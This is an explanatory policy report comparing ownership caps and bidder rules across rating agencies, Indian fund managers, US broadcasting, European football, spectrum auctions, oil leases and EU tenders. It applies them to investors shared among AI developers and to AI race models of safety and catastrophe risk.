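Existing rules forbid some overlapping stakes outright in EU credit rating agencies, Indian mutual fund managers, US broadcasters and European football clubs. They differ most in what they treat as ownership. The EU and Indian rules use a fixed percentage of shares or votes, the football rules depend on how much influence an owner has, and the US broadcasting rules combine the two.

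| | EU rating agencies | Indian fund managers | US broadcasters | European football clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 5% of a second agency | 10% of a second manager | A set number of stations in each market | Decisive influence over one club per competition |
| What counts | Capital or votes | Shares or votes, including those of associates | Votes from 5%, or 20% for funds, insurers and banks; some loans, non-voting stock and contracts | Votes, management roles, any other means of steering decisions |
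| Main exemption | Holdings in diversified funds | Extra time after a merger | Finance that helps small firms buy stations | Shares that an independent trustee controls |
| Consequence | None in the article itself | Order to sell, or loss of registration | Refusal to transfer a licence | One club loses its place |

### Credit rating agencies in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013), which is still in force, added the 5% limit to the law on rating agencies as Article 6a. ESMA's *Article 6a(1)(a)* (2023) explains that investors who already owned 5% of more than one agency on November 15, 2011 had until June 2014 to comply with the limit on capital, a year longer than everyone else. The November date was the day the European Commission proposed the rule, so nobody could gain the extra year by buying shares during negotiations.

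From June 2013, credit rating agencies also had to identify their holders of 5% or more. Supervisors need that information because Article 6a applies to shareholders, but ESMA supervises the agencies, not everyone who buys their shares.

The official text published by ESMA appears to have a gap. It applies to anyone with 5% of a rating agency or of a company that controls one. It forbids such an investor to hold 5% of "any other credit rating agency", but doesn't mention that agency's parent company. Read literally, the text allows an investor to hold 5% of two parent companies, because the investor owns no capital in the second agency itself. A court might read the text more broadly, since investors could otherwise avoid the limit on capital by holding shares in the second agency's parent company.

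The gap matters because the two largest agencies belong to listed companies, Moody's and S&P Global. Vanguard and BlackRock have each held more than 5% of both for years. They might also rely on the exemption for diversified funds, although it may not cover them. The limit has not stopped the industry's largest shared investors from holding stakes in both companies. It may have stopped a bank or a bond issuer from buying into several agencies, but there would be no record of the purchases it prevented.

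The exemption for diversified funds lifts only the ban on owning 5% of a second agency's capital. The separate bans on controlling 5% of its votes or sitting on its board still apply. An investor could therefore own part of a second agency through a pension fund, but couldn't direct how the fund voted those shares. Article 6a also exempts agencies in the same group, so one parent company can own several.

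### Mutual fund managers in India

India's financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), adopted a similar limit in 2018. It applies to *sponsors*, the companies that set up mutual funds and usually own most of the firm that manages them. A sponsor may not own 10% or more of a competing fund manager or have a representative on its board. The same limit applies to any other investor that owns 10% or more of one manager. If a merger put an investor over the limit, the 2018 rule gave it a year to comply.

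SEBI has since rewritten its mutual fund regulations. The new version took effect on April 1, 2026 and includes rules on shareholdings by a sponsor, its associates and its group companies, according to ABCAUS's *SEBI notifies the Securities and Exchange Board of India (Mutual Funds) Regulations*.

The definition of "associate" largely determines whose shares the limit covers. SEBI's *Mutual Funds Regulations 2026* (2026) define the term to include anyone who controls the sponsor or the fund manager and anyone they control. It also includes a company that shares a director, officer or employee with the fund manager, unless that person is an independent director. If a private equity fund sponsors a mutual fund, companies in which it holds 10% or more can be associates too. A sponsor therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing its shares among companies it controls.

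SEBI enforced the limit against the State Bank of India, the Life Insurance Corporation of India and Bank of Baroda, all state-owned. Each sponsored its own mutual funds and held about 18% of a rival, UTI Asset Management. The government had created this overlap when it reorganised UTI in the early 2000s and made the three institutions its owners. They missed SEBI's original deadline of March 2019. In December 2019 SEBI ordered them to cut their stakes below 10% within about a year, and they sold the excess when UTI listed on the stock market in autumn 2020.

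The sale nearly halved each institution's incentive to go easy on UTI but did not remove it, since each kept just under 10%.

SEBI had unusually strong power to enforce its order because the investors were in the business it regulates. Under the 2026 regulations, ABCAUS reports, it can suspend or cancel a registration, stop existing funds from taking new money, or block the launch of new funds. Compliance still took more than two and a half years from when the limit was adopted. A regulator would have less power over an investor that needed nothing from it.

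### Broadcasters in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, limits how many stations one owner may have in a local market. For instance, one owner may have up to eight radio stations in a market with at least 45. The FCC's *Multiple ownership* (2021) contains the attribution rules, which later amendments have not changed.

These limits also apply to minority shareholders, because holding 5% of a station's voting stock counts as an interest in that station, just as full ownership does. If nine companies each owned one radio station in the same large market, an ordinary investor could hold 5% of the votes in only eight of them.

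Investment companies, insurers and bank trust departments have a higher threshold of 20%, which they lose if one of their representatives is an officer or director of the broadcaster. This treats large funds much more generously than a flat 5% limit would. A fund with no such representatives could own 15% of every broadcaster in a market without any of those stakes counting, even though it might well be the largest shareholder in all of them.

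For stakes held through a chain of companies, the FCC multiplies the percentages but treats any link above 50% as complete ownership. Suppose an investor owns 10% of company X, X owns 60% of company Y, and Y owns 25% of a broadcaster. Because X owns more than half of Y, the FCC treats X as owning the full 25%. The investor's share is 10% of that, or 2.5%, which is too little to count.

Non-voting stock, options and convertible notes generally don't count toward ownership limits until their holder converts them into voting stock. In 1999 the FCC noted that, under the rules it was then changing, an investor could supply more than 50% of a station's money through debt and non-voting stock without counting toward the limits.

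The FCC responded with the *equity-debt-plus* test, which adds together all of an investor's shares in a station and loans to it. The total counts as ownership if it exceeds 33% of the station's combined equity and debt and the investor either has an interest that already counts in another station in the same market or supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming hours.

Suppose a television station has $60 million of equity and $40 million of debt. A programme supplier owns $20 million of its non-voting stock and has lent it $14 million, which together make up 34% of the station's equity and debt. If the station broadcasts around the clock and the supplier provides 30 hours a week, it supplies 18% of the programming and its investment counts toward the ownership limit. At 20 hours, the share would be 12%, and the investment would count only if the supplier also had an interest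 in a competing station. An investor with no such ties could supply 60% of the money without its investment counting.

The FCC says the test is meant to identify the interests that cause concern without unduly disrupting the flow of capital, while remaining predictable and easy to apply. Under the test, funding raises more concern when the funder is also a supplier, as some investors in AI developers are.

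Some contracts count toward an ownership cap even without any investment. If a radio company sells more than 15% of the advertising time of another station in its market, the FCC treats it as having an interest in that station. The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2014) extended this rule to television. The agency later reversed itself, and after long litigation the FCC (2021) confirmed that the television rule no longer applied.

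The FCC mostly enforces its limits before a purchase, because a broadcasting licence can't change hands without its consent. It generally doesn't use its local limits to break up existing groups, but the owner of an oversized group usually can't sell it intact to a single buyer. Under the FCC's *Instructions for Ownership Report for Commercial Broadcast Stations*, once every two years and again after a licence changes hands, stations must report every interest that counts. Each company in a chain of owners files its own report if its interest counts.

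### The end of the national television cap

Under a separate national limit, the FCC barred a company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39% of American households. This cap was looser than the local ones, since stations in different cities don't compete for the same viewers. The percentage changed over time.

The FCC first set the limit at three stations in 1941. According to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), it rose to five stations in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984. In 1985 the agency added a limit of 25% of households. Congress had the agency raise that limit to 35% in 1996, and it later became 39%.

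Under the 39% cap, a company with only ultra-high-frequency (UHF) stations could reach 78% of households, because the FCC counted only half of the households in a UHF station's market. The FCC applied this discount because analogue UHF signals reached fewer people. Digital broadcasting removed that technical reason by 2009, but the discount stayed in the rules.

In March 2026 the FCC let the broadcaster Nexstar buy a rival, TEGNA, by waiving the national limit. Its staff reasoned that Nexstar would still own less than 15% of television stations and that larger station groups could bargain better with the national networks. Less than five months later, the agency voted 2–1 to abolish the limit.

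The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027. The FCC (2026) argues that reviewing each deal will let it approve good deals and reject bad ones without having to justify a waiver. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026) dissents, arguing that Congress set the 39% figure in law and only Congress can change it. The repeal does not cover the local ownership limits, which the FCC is reviewing separately.

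### Football clubs

UEFA, which runs the main European club competitions, forbids anyone to have control or decisive influence over two clubs in the same competition. Someone who owned both could gain by having one lose when they played each other. A majority of votes meets this test, as does any other means of exercising decisive influence over a club's decisions.

Owners have often complied by putting their shares in a *blind trust*, where an independent trustee controls the shares and the owner can't give instructions. In 2024 the owners of Manchester City did this with their shares in Girona, and the owners of Manchester United did it with their shares in Nice, so that all four clubs could play in European competitions. A trust removes the owner's influence for a while, but the owner still benefits if the club does well and can expect to get the shares back.

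The English club Crystal Palace failed to make such an arrangement in time. The American businessman John Textor had a 43% stake in Palace and also had influence over the French club Lyon, according to theScore's *Crystal Palace lose appeal against demotion to Conference League*. Both clubs qualified for the 2025–26 Europa League, UEFA's second-tier competition. UEFA assessed ownership on March 1, 2025, but Palace didn't qualify until it won the FA Cup in May, and Textor agreed to sell his stake after that.

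According to the law firm Fox Mandal, UEFA found on July 11 that both clubs had broken the rule and moved Palace down to the Conference League, its third-tier competition. Lyon kept its place because it had finished higher in its domestic league. Palace appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which settles disputes over sports bodies' decisions. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2025) found that, on the assessment date, Textor had shares in both clubs and was a board member with decisive influence over both. It also held that the rules gave no flexibility to clubs that complied after that date.

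Palace complained of unequal treatment. Nottingham Forest, which took Palace's place in the Europa League, had the same owner as the Greek club Olympiakos. That owner put Forest into a blind trust in late April, also after the March 1 deadline. Inside World Football's *Crystal Palace lose CAS appeal to be reinstated in Europa League* reports evidence from Palace that UEFA had told only members of the European Club Association that they had until May 31 to set up a trust. The court dismissed the complaint.

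The full reasons, published on October 31, set a low threshold for influence. Football Legal's *Multi-Club Ownership* (2025) summarises them as treating any formal management role as involvement in a club, and the legal or economic ability to steer its key decisions as decisive influence. An investor can therefore have decisive influence without a majority of the votes.

The National Football League (NFL) and the National Basketball Association (NBA) both let an investment fund own stakes in several teams. The NFL began allowing this in 2024, and approved funds can buy up to 10% of a team. The NBA already allowed it, with a limit of 20%. These funds don't run the teams, so they can't choose the players or the coach.

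A fund that owns 10% of both teams in a final still has little reason to care which one wins. The American leagues accept this because the fund has little power to affect the result, while UEFA worries about owners who do have that power. Neither tries to remove every shared financial interest. American teams also share much of their television income, so their owners have a common interest in the league's success whether or not they share an investor.

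### Certainty and cost

A fixed threshold is easier to obey than a test of influence. An investor with 4% of one Indian fund manager and 60% of another can tell that it is within SEBI's limit without assessing its influence over either firm. Textor's position at Palace required a judgment about influence. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers work on such disputes, reports that the case involved a rushed exchange of written arguments and a 10-hour hearing in Lausanne. The ruling came a month after Palace's demotion, and the reasons were published more than two months after the ruling.

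A threshold would not have saved Palace, though, because Textor's 43% stake on March 1 would have exceeded a limit of 10% or even 30%. The club lost partly because UEFA combined a flexible test of influence with a fixed date. A fixed date can be hard on people who don't yet know whether the rule will apply to them. Palace would have had to rearrange its ownership before winning the match that took it into Europe.

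How easy a threshold is to apply also depends on what counts toward it. The EU's limit is only a few lines long, which leaves doubt about how it treats parent companies and large funds. The FCC's attribution rules cover trusts, partnerships, chains of companies, loans and supply contracts, and a broadcaster may need a lawyer to work through them. But the FCC can use documents to answer most questions about what counts, while a test of influence may also need evidence about who persuaded whom.

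Fixed limits can also force harmless investors to sell. The Indian institutions had to sell nearly half of their UTI shares, and SEBI did not have to show that they had weakened competition. A forced seller may get a poor price if buyers know about the deadline. UTI's stock market listing gave the institutions a large group of buyers at the right time, but a regulator can't count on that.

Case-by-case review can avoid such mistakes, but it gives officials more power over the companies they judge. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, has said the agency will consider factors such as commitment to local journalism and "viewpoint diversity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC votes in favor of lifting limits on TV station ownership* (2026). Critics fear this will favour owners who support President Trump. They point out that the FCC called in the licences of Disney's stations for early review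 a day after Trump demanded that Disney's ABC network fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. A numerical cap would give officials less room to apply such pressure, although a power to grant waivers would restore some of that room.

The FCC has defended both approaches. In an order issued less than three years before the repeal, the FCC (2024) kept a ban that effectively prevents mergers among the four largest networks, ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC. It rejected the argument that ordinary competition law would be enough, reasoning that this law would not cover some harms to viewers and local stations. The ban and the national cap involve different facts, but the agency's leadership also changed between the two decisions.

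### How owners get around the rules

Investors usually respond to a threshold by keeping their stakes just below it, since the rule gives them no reason to hold less. The Indian institutions did so openly, and SEBI's order allowed it. A drafter who thinks a 9.9% stake is almost as troublesome as a 10% one has to choose a lower threshold.

A more serious problem is that owners can keep the benefit a rule was meant to limit by changing its legal form. In 2021 the FCC generally barred one company from owning two of the four most-watched television stations in a market. Some broadcasters got around the ban by buying the right to show a major network's programmes and showing them on a low-power station or a spare channel of a station they already owned. Neither counted as another station, so one company could have two of the most popular networks in a market without breaking the limit.

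The FCC's 2024 order closed this route. Broadcasters challenged the order, and a federal appeals court ruled on the dispute in *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC* (Shepherd, 2025). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which wants the local limits repealed, reads the ruling as allowing the FCC only to loosen its ownership rules in its regular reviews, not to tighten them. If that is right, owners can keep looking for gaps in the rules, but the FCC has lost its usual way of closing them.

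Owners find it harder to avoid an influence test by changing the form of a stake, because a judge can look at what an owner is able to do. They respond by changing who formally decides, for which they resign from boards, transfer shares to relatives or set up trusts. The authority must then judge whether the owner has really given up influence.

The FCC's rules on trusts turn that judgment into a checklist. Shares in a trust still count as the owner's if the owner can vote them, or can cancel the trust or replace the trustee at will. They also count if the trustee is a relative or has other business with the owner. The trust must hold all of the owner's voting stock in the broadcaster. These rules catch the obvious shams, but a friendly trustee could still guess what the owner wants.

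The FCC's equity-debt-plus test shows that a fixed threshold can account for some of the same concerns. The FCC identified the relationships that make an investment influential and attached numbers to them. An investor doesn't need a hearing to check whether it supplies 15% of the programming. But regulators have to think of each relationship in advance, so the test would miss a supplier that gained its power through technical support, for example.

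### Evidence that the caps changed conduct

The clearest evidence shows that caps change who owns or controls firms. Three Indian institutions sold shares they would probably otherwise have kept, and European football owners have handed control of clubs to trustees. These changes show that a regulator can make large investors comply, but not that the firms then competed harder.

In India, a researcher could test this by comparing the fees and sales efforts of the three institutions' own funds before and after they reduced their stakes in UTI, with other fund managers as a control group. The test would be difficult because the sale came during the pandemic and the three institutions kept almost 10% each. There appears to be no such study, and none on how Article 6a has affected the quality or price of credit ratings.

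American broadcasting has had ownership limits for much longer, but the FCC has often had to judge them with little data. In its last completed review, it asked about the costs and benefits of the ban on network mergers, and nobody provided figures. It kept the ban based on general reasoning about competition and local programming. When it repealed the national cap, it relied on a finding, first made in 2003, that the cap was not needed for competition or diversity of views. It also described its experience without a national radio limit since 1996 as positive.

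UEFA's rule for football is the exception because it doesn't depend on changing anyone's behaviour. Once UEFA moved Palace to another competition, Palace and Lyon could not meet in the Europa League, whatever Textor wanted. A regulator of ordinary companies can't separate competitors in this way, because its rule is meant to make them compete in the same market.

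## How do limits on backing several rival bidders work?

An auction organiser can restrict shared investors without forcing anyone to sell shares, because it decides who may enter and knows every competitor once applications close. Governments have written such restrictions into the bidding rules for radio frequencies, offshore oil leases and public contracts.

### What a shared investor can do to an auction

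An investor with stakes in two bidders could arrange for each to leave certain licences to the other. It could also pass information between them, perhaps without meaning to. A bidder that wants to bid higher often has to ask its backers for more money, and they can estimate how much higher from the size of the request. US spectrum rules therefore treat a call for capital as bidding information, according to CustomsMobile's *General Procedures*, a copy of the federal text.

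A bidder may also bid less without any message from its investor. Suppose a government sells one licence by sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. The licence is worth $100 million to company A and $80 million to company B, and both know this. If they have no shared owner, A has to bid about $80 million to win, because B would profit from outbidding anything lower.

Now suppose one investor owns 10% of each company, and B's managers give A's profit a weight κ of 0.2, as in the earlier example with two founders. If A bids *p* million dollars, B can beat the bid and earn 80 − *p*, or lose and count a fifth of A's profit as its own. B wants to win only if

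80 − *p* > 0.2 × (100 − *p*),

which holds for prices below $75 million. A can therefore win with a bid of $75 million, and the government loses $5 million. If κ is 0.5, the price falls to $60 million. At 0.8, B would rather let A have the licence for nothing than compete for it, so only a minimum price protects the seller. A cross-holding works in the same way. If B owned 13.4% of A, as Google does of Anthropic, B would stop at about $77 million.

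The investor would like B to go further and not bid at all. Its 10% stake in A earns it $2 million if A pays $80 million for the licence, but $8 million if A pays a minimum price of $20 million. Whether B's managers would go along with this is as uncertain as it is for ordinary prices. But the investor's task is easier in an auction because it has to influence one decision instead of thousands.

An independent bidder would reduce the harm. If the licence were worth $78 million to company C, which shares no owner with the others, A would have to pay about $78 million to win, whatever B did. Real bidders also don't know exactly what a licence is worth to their rivals, so a company that holds back may lose one it could have won cheaply.

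### US spectrum auctions

The FCC tightened its bidding rules after an auction in which one investor backed two of the most successful bidders. Judge Pillard (2017) describes the arrangement in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*. SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless were each at most two weeks old when they applied to bid in Auction 97, which began in November 2014. DISH, a large satellite television company, held an indirect 85% stake in each and supplied about 98% of the money for their winning bids. The three companies had agreed to coordinate their bidding, which the rules then allowed. SNR and Northstar won 43.5% of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion, then claimed a 25% discount meant for very small businesses.

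A shared backer can distort an auction by adding bids as well as by holding them back. Joan Marsh of AT&T, a competing bidder, complained that DISH and its two partners had routinely placed three bids on the same licence. After DISH dropped out, the partners kept placing two, according to her account in RCR Wireless. Bidders could see how many bids a licence had attracted but not who had made them, so duplicate bids could make the licence look more contested than it was and scare others away.

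SNR and Northstar described DISH as a purely passive investor, but the FCC looked at what their contracts allowed them to do. Neither company could borrow more than $25 million from other lenders, sell its business in the first ten years without DISH's consent, or pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission. DISH also managed almost all of their operations. As Pillard explains, the court accepted that DISH controlled both companies, so its revenue counted as theirs and made them far too big for the discount. But it ruled that the FCC should have given them a chance to change the contracts.

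SNR and Northstar had paid for only some of their licences and owed penalties on the rest. Judge Millett (2022) rejected their second appeal to win back the discount. The FCC (2026) then agreed to a settlement whose size depended on the results of Auction 113. It resold the unpaid licences in that auction in June 2026, more than 11 years after the original auction.

Since 2015, nobody has been allowed to file more than one application for an auction or to control more than one applicant. Holding half of the votes counts as control. Choosing half of the board, hiring and firing the top executives, or playing an integral role in management decisions may also count. If one person controls two applicants, at most one of them may bid. The rule has an exception for some old rural partnerships, but none for applicants who can show that they would bid independently.

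Applicants must also name everyone who directly or indirectly owns 10% or more of them, according to the FCC's procedures for Auction 113. They certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have no agreement with another applicant about bids, bidding strategy or the structure of the market after the auction. The three national mobile networks, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, may not make such an agreement with an applicant even if they are not bidding. Smaller companies can still pool their money in a joint venture that bids as a single applicant.

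An investor may hold non-controlling stakes in several applicants. When the FCC rewrote the rules, King Street Wireless asked it to forbid holdings in more than one bidder above a "reasonable" threshold, and Spectrum Financial proposed a ceiling well below 50%. The agency set no ceiling because it thought its ban on joint bidding and its limits on communication dealt with the problem. It also decided that an agreement solely to provide funding is not joint bidding.

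Investors in several applicants to an FCC auction can keep their shares but must keep the applicants' bidding information separate. CustomsMobile reproduces an official example in which an investor that owns 10% of one applicant wants to buy part of a competitor. It may do so if it certifies that it will stay out of the bidding plans of at least one of them. A bidder that owns at least 10% of another bidder must have internal controls to ensure that no individual acting for it knows both bidders' plans. Nobody may place bids for two applicants. The FCC adds that internal controls will not outweigh specific evidence of a leak.

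Like other information barriers, these make coordination and leaks harder but don't remove the incentive to hold back. In the sealed-bid example, B stopped at $75 million without hearing anything from the investor.

### Offshore oil leases

The US government leases areas of seabed to the oil company that bids the most. Companies often bid together because drilling is expensive and risky. In 1975, Congress barred the largest producers from bidding with each other. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which runs the lease sales, applies the ban through eCFR's *Restrictions on Joint Bidding*.

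The ban covers companies that produce more than 1.6 million barrels a day worldwide, counting natural gas as its equivalent in oil. BOEM publishes a list of them twice a year. The list for sales from May to October is based on production from the previous July to December, and the list for November to April is based on production from January to June. Each company above the threshold must report that it is by a fixed date. BOEM can ask for detailed figures, and it can cancel a lease if the company misstated its production. A company can appeal being listed.

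The list sorts companies into groups, each made up of a producer and its affiliates. Members of one group may bid together but not with members of another. The list for May to October 2026 had seven groups, according to PolicyRisk's *Big Oil Firms Banned from Teaming Up on Ocean Leases*. BOEM rejects a forbidden joint bid entirely. It also rejects a separate bid if the bidder has already agreed to share the lease with a company in another group. An unlisted company may not act as a go-between by promising parts of a lease to two groups.

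In calculating whether it meets the threshold, a company must count all the production of its parents and subsidiaries, and a proportionate share of the production of any company in which it has an interest of 5% or more. For example, a company that produces 1.5 million barrels a day and owns 25% of another that produces 600,000 must add 150,000 barrels, which brings it to 1.65 million and puts it on the list. If it owned 4%, it would add nothing. The rule also counts interests that come from contracts, so a company can't avoid it just by replacing shares with an agreement about control or output.

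The list stops two large producers from submitting a joint bid, but it doesn't stop a fund from owning shares in both while they bid separately. BOEM can lift the ban if, after an opportunity for a hearing, it finds that extremely high costs in an area would otherwise prevent exploration.

The economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter found in *Joint Bidding in Federal OCS Auctions* (1992) that the largest companies seldom bid with one another in these sales, even when it was legal. They more often partnered with smaller firms, which could contribute money. The ban therefore probably prevented fewer partnerships than its supporters might have expected.

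In 2008, Hendricks, Porter and Guofu Tan published an explanation of why the big companies had not teamed up more often. Each company has its own survey of the seabed, but none knows how much oil is there. A company with an encouraging survey may prefer to bid alone rather than share the area with partners whose surveys were poor. Bidders also fear the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win and overpay. Partners that pool their surveys can judge an area more accurately, so a joint bid may bring in a company that would otherwise have stayed away. A ban on joint bidding removes this benefit along with the risk of collusion.

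### Linked bidders for EU public contracts

European law takes almost the opposite approach to the FCC's rule on common control. In 2003 the Milan Chamber of Commerce invited bids for a courier contract. The bidders included Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, and SDA, which Poste Italiane owned through another company. A third bidder, Assitur, asked the Chamber to exclude both. Italian law banned companies under common control from competing for the same public works contract, and an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such a ban was lawful.

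The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Assitur* (C-538/07) in 2009 that governments may not automatically ban linked companies from bidding against each other for the same contract. Governments may try to keep bids independent, but an automatic ban goes further than necessary, because companies in a group can have separate managers and rules that keep their offers confidential. It would also leave fewer bidders. The authority must therefore let linked companies show that the link did not affect their bids. It may exclude the companies if it finds that the link affected their bids in any way.

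In a 2018 case about waste collection in Lithuania (C-531/16), the Court added that linked bidders don't have to disclose their connection unless national law or the tender documents require it. But an authority that has reason to doubt their independence must investigate, and may not give them the contract if it finds that they coordinated their offers. An authority that wants to check for shared investors would therefore do well to ask about them in the tender documents.

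The *Assitur* ruling concerned a parent and a company it wholly owned. If an authority can't automatically exclude such a pair, automatically excluding two companies just because the same investor holds 5% of each would be very hard to defend. An authority running an EU tender could still require the companies to disclose the investor and explain how they kept their bids separate.

Timing explains part of the difference between the two systems. The FCC considered reviewing some joint bidding agreements individually, but decided this could delay its auctions too much. It has to settle who may bid before hundreds of licences go on sale at once. An authority with a few written offers can compare them and question the bidders before it awards the contract. Individual review is fairer to honest bidders, but it gives dishonest ones a chance to persuade the authority not to exclude them.

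### How a bidder rule differs from a standing cap

Auction 113 shows how little a bidder rule requires of investors. The application deadline of February 11, 2026 fixed the list of possible rivals. By May 1 the FCC had found 17 of the 19 applicants qualified (FCC, *17 Applicants Qualified to Bid in Auction 113*, 2026). Bidding ran from June 2 to June 23. Seven companies won 200 licences for about $3.57 billion (FCC, *Winning Bidders Announced for Auction 113*, 2026). The ban on sharing bidding information ended after July 13, the deadline for winners' down payments.

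The auction restrictions lasted about five months. An investor that controlled two possible bidders could comply by entering only one of them and keep its shares in both. A standing cap, such as the EU's 5% limit for credit rating agencies, applies at all times and may force an investor to sell shares. It also needs a definition of "competitor" that stays accurate as companies change their products, whereas an auctioneer can identify the competitors from their applications.

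The short duration of a bidder rule is also its main limitation, because AI developers compete for customers all year and most of that competition has no application deadline.

Checks on bidders before an auction are also limited, because the FCC relies at first on what applicants certify about themselves and examines winners more closely afterwards. It let SNR and Northstar bid in 2014 and rejected their claim to be small businesses only after they had won. By then, undoing the result meant reselling the licences.

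### Government contracts and public computing for AI

A government tender for AI models comes closest to these auctions. The buyer knows who the bidders are, can ask who owns them, and can set conditions before opening the offers. Google might offer Gemini while Anthropic offers Claude. Google's stake in Anthropic would then give it a slight reason to ask for a higher price, which is how a bidder holds back in a tender to supply a service.

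If the buyer copied the spectrum rules, Google and Anthropic could both still bid, because Google does not control Anthropic. Google would have to keep information about Anthropic's offer from the staff who prepared its own. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic would be large enough to disclose. But no investor is known to own 10% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the application forms would leave out nearly all the overlap between those two. The buyer would need a much lower disclosure threshold to identify the venture funds invested in both.

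SpaceX has already come under the spectrum rules as a bidder. The FCC listed Space Exploration Holdings, a SpaceX company, among the applicants for Auction 113. Alphabet's stake of about 4% in SpaceX was well below the 10% at which an applicant must name an owner. The auction was for radio licences, so it is not evidence about competition between AI models, but it shows that a frontier AI developer can take part in a sale with such a rule.

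No tender for AI models or publicly funded computing appears to have excluded bidders because they shared an investor. US federal tenders have long asked bidders to certify that they set their prices independently. This certification rules out collusion but not common ownership. Governments have tended to buy from several developers at once. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A shared investor has less to gain from making one company hold back when every serious bidder can win a contract.

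If a government gives developers free time on a supercomputer, they compete for a share of a fixed supply without bidding money. One owner could gain by having several companies apply separately. The FCC's rule of one application per controlling owner would prevent this and would be easy to copy. It would not affect a venture fund that owns 2% of every applicant.

A tender to build the supercomputer would need a wider rule, because the same chipmaker might supply several of the bidders and own shares in some of them. The chipmaker would learn about bidders' plans from their requests for quotes, whether or not it was an investor. A buyer worried about leaks would have to ask bidders about their suppliers as well as their owners. The same applies to a tender for AI models if developers offer them through a cloud company, since one cloud company could resell models in two competing bids.

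## Would fewer shared investors make AI development safer?

Rules against backing several bidders are based on the idea that hard competition is good for the buyer. Among AI developers, hard competition may also be dangerous, because a company that spends two extra months testing a model can lose customers to one that doesn't. If shared investors soften competition, they might reduce this pressure to rush, and a cap on them would then make development less safe. But the same investors might push every developer to build and sell faster.

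### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which much of the later work on AI races cites, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

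A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

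*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss shared owners, so applying their model to them is an inference. If teams care only about profit and the loser earns nothing, enmity is 1. Managers who gave the rival's profit a weight of κ relative to their own would value its success κ times as much as their own, so enmity would fall to 1 − κ. A stake like Google's in Anthropic would give a κ of 0.134. If both teams had that κ, the chance of disaster in the model would fall from 50% to 42%.

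However, an investor in both teams might also tell each about the other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, partly because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A higher µ means that skill matters more and risk-taking less.

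| What each team knows | µ = 1, κ = 0 | µ = 1, κ = 0.134 | µ = 2, κ = 0 | µ = 2, κ = 0.134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 64% | 33% | 29% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 62% | 42% | 37% |

Real developers know a fair amount about their own progress, so the second row is the more natural starting point. An investor who lowered enmity and revealed everything would reduce the risk from 67% to 62% if µ were 1, but raise it from 33% to 37% if µ were 2.

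Some enmity has nothing to do with money, since a founder who expects a rival to misuse powerful AI will want to beat it whoever owns the shares. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the votes, so its κ may be close to zero. If it is, shared investors would barely change the race. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns more generally that the model's simplifying assumptions may not match real races.

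### Slower research and shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time to the problem. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

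These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research. The model is more useful for explaining why they go so fast. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by about 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The racing developer requires a larger reduction because it may lose the prize to a rival if it delays, and because it counts only its own third of the danger it creates.

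A profit weight would reduce both effects. If every developer put a weight κ on each rival's payoff, Gan's equations would imply a required reduction of

(0.0075 + 0.075 × (1 − κ)) / (1 + 2κ).

This is 0.057 with a κ of 0.134, and 0.05 with a κ of about 0.19. The second value is the same as in Gan's race between two developers, which takes about 28 months and carries a 53% risk. A modest amount of common ownership could therefore have as much effect as removing one of three competitors. But this extension is again an inference, and it assumes all three developers take their rivals' profits into account.

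What the owners ask for also matters. When Gan raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the racing developers responded by putting more into capability research as well, and the risk fell only to 54%. An investor who demanded more safety work without addressing speed might reduce the risk less than they hoped.

Shared investors also have no financial reason to count harm to the public that doesn't affect their portfolios. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at its own steady rate. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low enough, racing earns both firms more than keeping to a safe pace. An investor who owned half of each firm would then prefer racing too, even if a disaster would harm the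 public far more than the firms.

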